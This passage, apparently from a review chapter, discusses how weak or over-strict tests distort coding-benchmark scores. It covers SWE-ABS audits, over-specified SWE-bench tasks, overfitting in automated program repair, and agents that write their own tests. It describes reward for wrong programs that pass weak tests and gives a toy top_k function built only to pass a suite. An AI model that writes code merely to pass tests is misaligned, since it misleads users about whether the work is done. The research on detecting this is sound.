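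In one Django issue, the program has to pass a password to another program as text. The developers' test used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a numeric password.

Yu and colleagues' system, SWE-ABS, strengthens such tests in two steps. GPT-5 first writes tests for lines that are connected to the fix but that the existing tests don't cover. It then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass all the tests so far, and adds a test to reject each one. Yu and colleagues ran the stronger suites on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents. The suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place, and all 30 agents changed rank.

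Some of the rejected patches might have been correct. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests required details of the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before computing the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks altogether still gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%. They report a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks with a bad test. The share of correct patches that the suites rejected could be higher or lower.

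Audits give different estimates of how many passing patches are wrong. UTBoost, an earlier system that also adds generated tests, rejected only 1% of the same 11,041 patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. An audit finds only the faults its tests or reviewers expose, so the lower figures are not evidence that the remaining patches are correct.

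### Benchmark scores that are too low

The developers' tests can also be too strict. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for such over-specified tests in the same benchmark. They asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether the tests would accept every reasonable correct fix written by developers who knew the project and had read the issue but had not seen the tests or the original fix. A task counted as over-specified only if both models thought that some of these fixes would fail.

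Earlier evidence indicated which of 206 tasks were over-specified. This method flagged 89% of the over-specified tasks and 4% of the others. On the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. In one flagged task, a date field crashes if a user enters an enormous year. The issue requires only that the crash stop, but the test requires the exact text "0-0-0".

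The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap was more than 50 points at every difficulty level. Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 failed patches. Of these, 61% passed, which would raise the submissions' scores by up to 12 points.

Some of those patches may be wrong, because looser tests also accept more faulty code. When the model was told to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had previously failed passed. Without that instruction, it left those tests unchanged.

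The two audits therefore move the scores in opposite directions by roughly similar amounts, but these changes can't be assumed to cancel out, because stronger tests and looser tests affect different patches. A score of 78.8% on the original tests could be too high for one agent and too low for another, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one agent is better.

### Passing tests without solving the task

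A weak suite can reward programs that don't do the job at all. This version of `top_k` passes tests 1, 7 and 9, the whole suite that survived the filters:

```python
def top_k(words, k):
    return ["a"]
```

The test that expects `["a","b"]` for k = 2, which the section on weak tests added to kill a mutant, rejects it.

Researchers met this problem in automated program repair long before language models. Repair systems search for a change that makes a program pass its tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews audits of these systems, which found that many accepted patches passed the tests but broke other functions. In one setup for PHP, the patched interpreter helped judge whether it passed its own tests.

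For two repair systems, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Widening the search could lower the number of correct repairs, because the system often stopped at a wrong patch before reaching a correct one. The review also cites a study in which novice programmers' patches fitted the visible tests too closely.

Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for passing tests also rewards wrong programs that the tests fail to catch. In He and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs for the hardest contest problems. Of the programs that passed the tests, 82% were wrong with TACO's tests, 89% with CodeContests' and 44% with HARDTESTS'. Rewards for wrong programs may be why training on TACO's tests slightly lowered the success rate of Qwen3-4B's single attempts.

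The results of both He and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues show that weak tests reward wrong code and that better tests can lead to better models. Neither group examined what kind of wrong programs its models learned to write, so the results don't show that the models learned tricks like always returning `["a"]`. A slow but otherwise correct program also counts as wrong in these figures.

The evidence from SWE-bench is similarly indirect. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the patches that only the stronger tests rejected, and attributed 47% to faulty logic and 35% to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. They suspect that training on test results encourages such shallow solutions. But the agents never saw the hidden tests, so they could not have tailored their patches to them, and an incomplete fix may be an ordinary mistake.

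### Agents that test their own code

Coding agents often write tests while they work and use the results to decide whether to revise their code. A wrong test can lead an agent to break correct code, and a weak one can lead it to stop revising too early.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' own tests made little difference to the final result. The study analysed runs of six models on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, a simple framework that gives the model a command line. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the tasks and wrote test files for 83.6%, while GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% and wrote test files for only 2.4%.

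In the five models that wrote enough of the files to compare, statements that printed a value outnumbered assertions, so the agents were mostly using the files to see what the code did rather than to test it.

The researchers then changed the prompts of four models, encouraging two to write test files and discouraging the other two.

| Model | Change to the prompt | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input tokens |
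|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant. For Kimi, the plausible range is from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the tests may have helped somewhat. GPT-5.2 newly solved 27 tasks and newly failed 27 others, but much of this could be chance because each prompt ran only once per task. The agents could also still run the project's existing tests, so they had less need for their own.

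*TDD-Agent*, by Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), reports a clear benefit in a different setting. Their agent writes tests for a missing function, writes the function, then runs the tests and can revise both the function and the tests for up to ten rounds. The comparison used 455 functions from RepoEval, a benchmark built from eight Python projects. The results were graded with each project's own tests, which the agent could not see.

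| Model | mini-SWE-agent | TDD-Agent, up to 5 rounds | TDD-Agent, up to 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 61.3% | 77.4% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.2% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 53.0% | 58.5% | 59.3% |

Extra computation explains little of GPT-5-mini's gain, because with five rounds it used only about 4% more input tokens than mini-SWE-agent. But the two agents also differ in their tools and instructions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of writing tests. A simpler experiment on LiveCodeBench comes closer to isolating it. GPT-5-mini solved 70.0% of the problems when prompted to write tests before the code, compared with 68.5% for the best of the other reasoning prompts.

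Different settings may explain most of the disagreement between the two studies. An agent on RepoEval had no other tests to run because the project's tests were hidden, whereas agents on SWE-bench had other tests available. Letting the agent revise its tests may also matter, although this carries the same risk as the repair loops that turn test 9 into test 8. The researchers checked for this by running the agent's tests on the correct function after each round. The share of suites that passed, their coverage and their mutation score generally rose, so the revisions corrected more tests than they spoiled.
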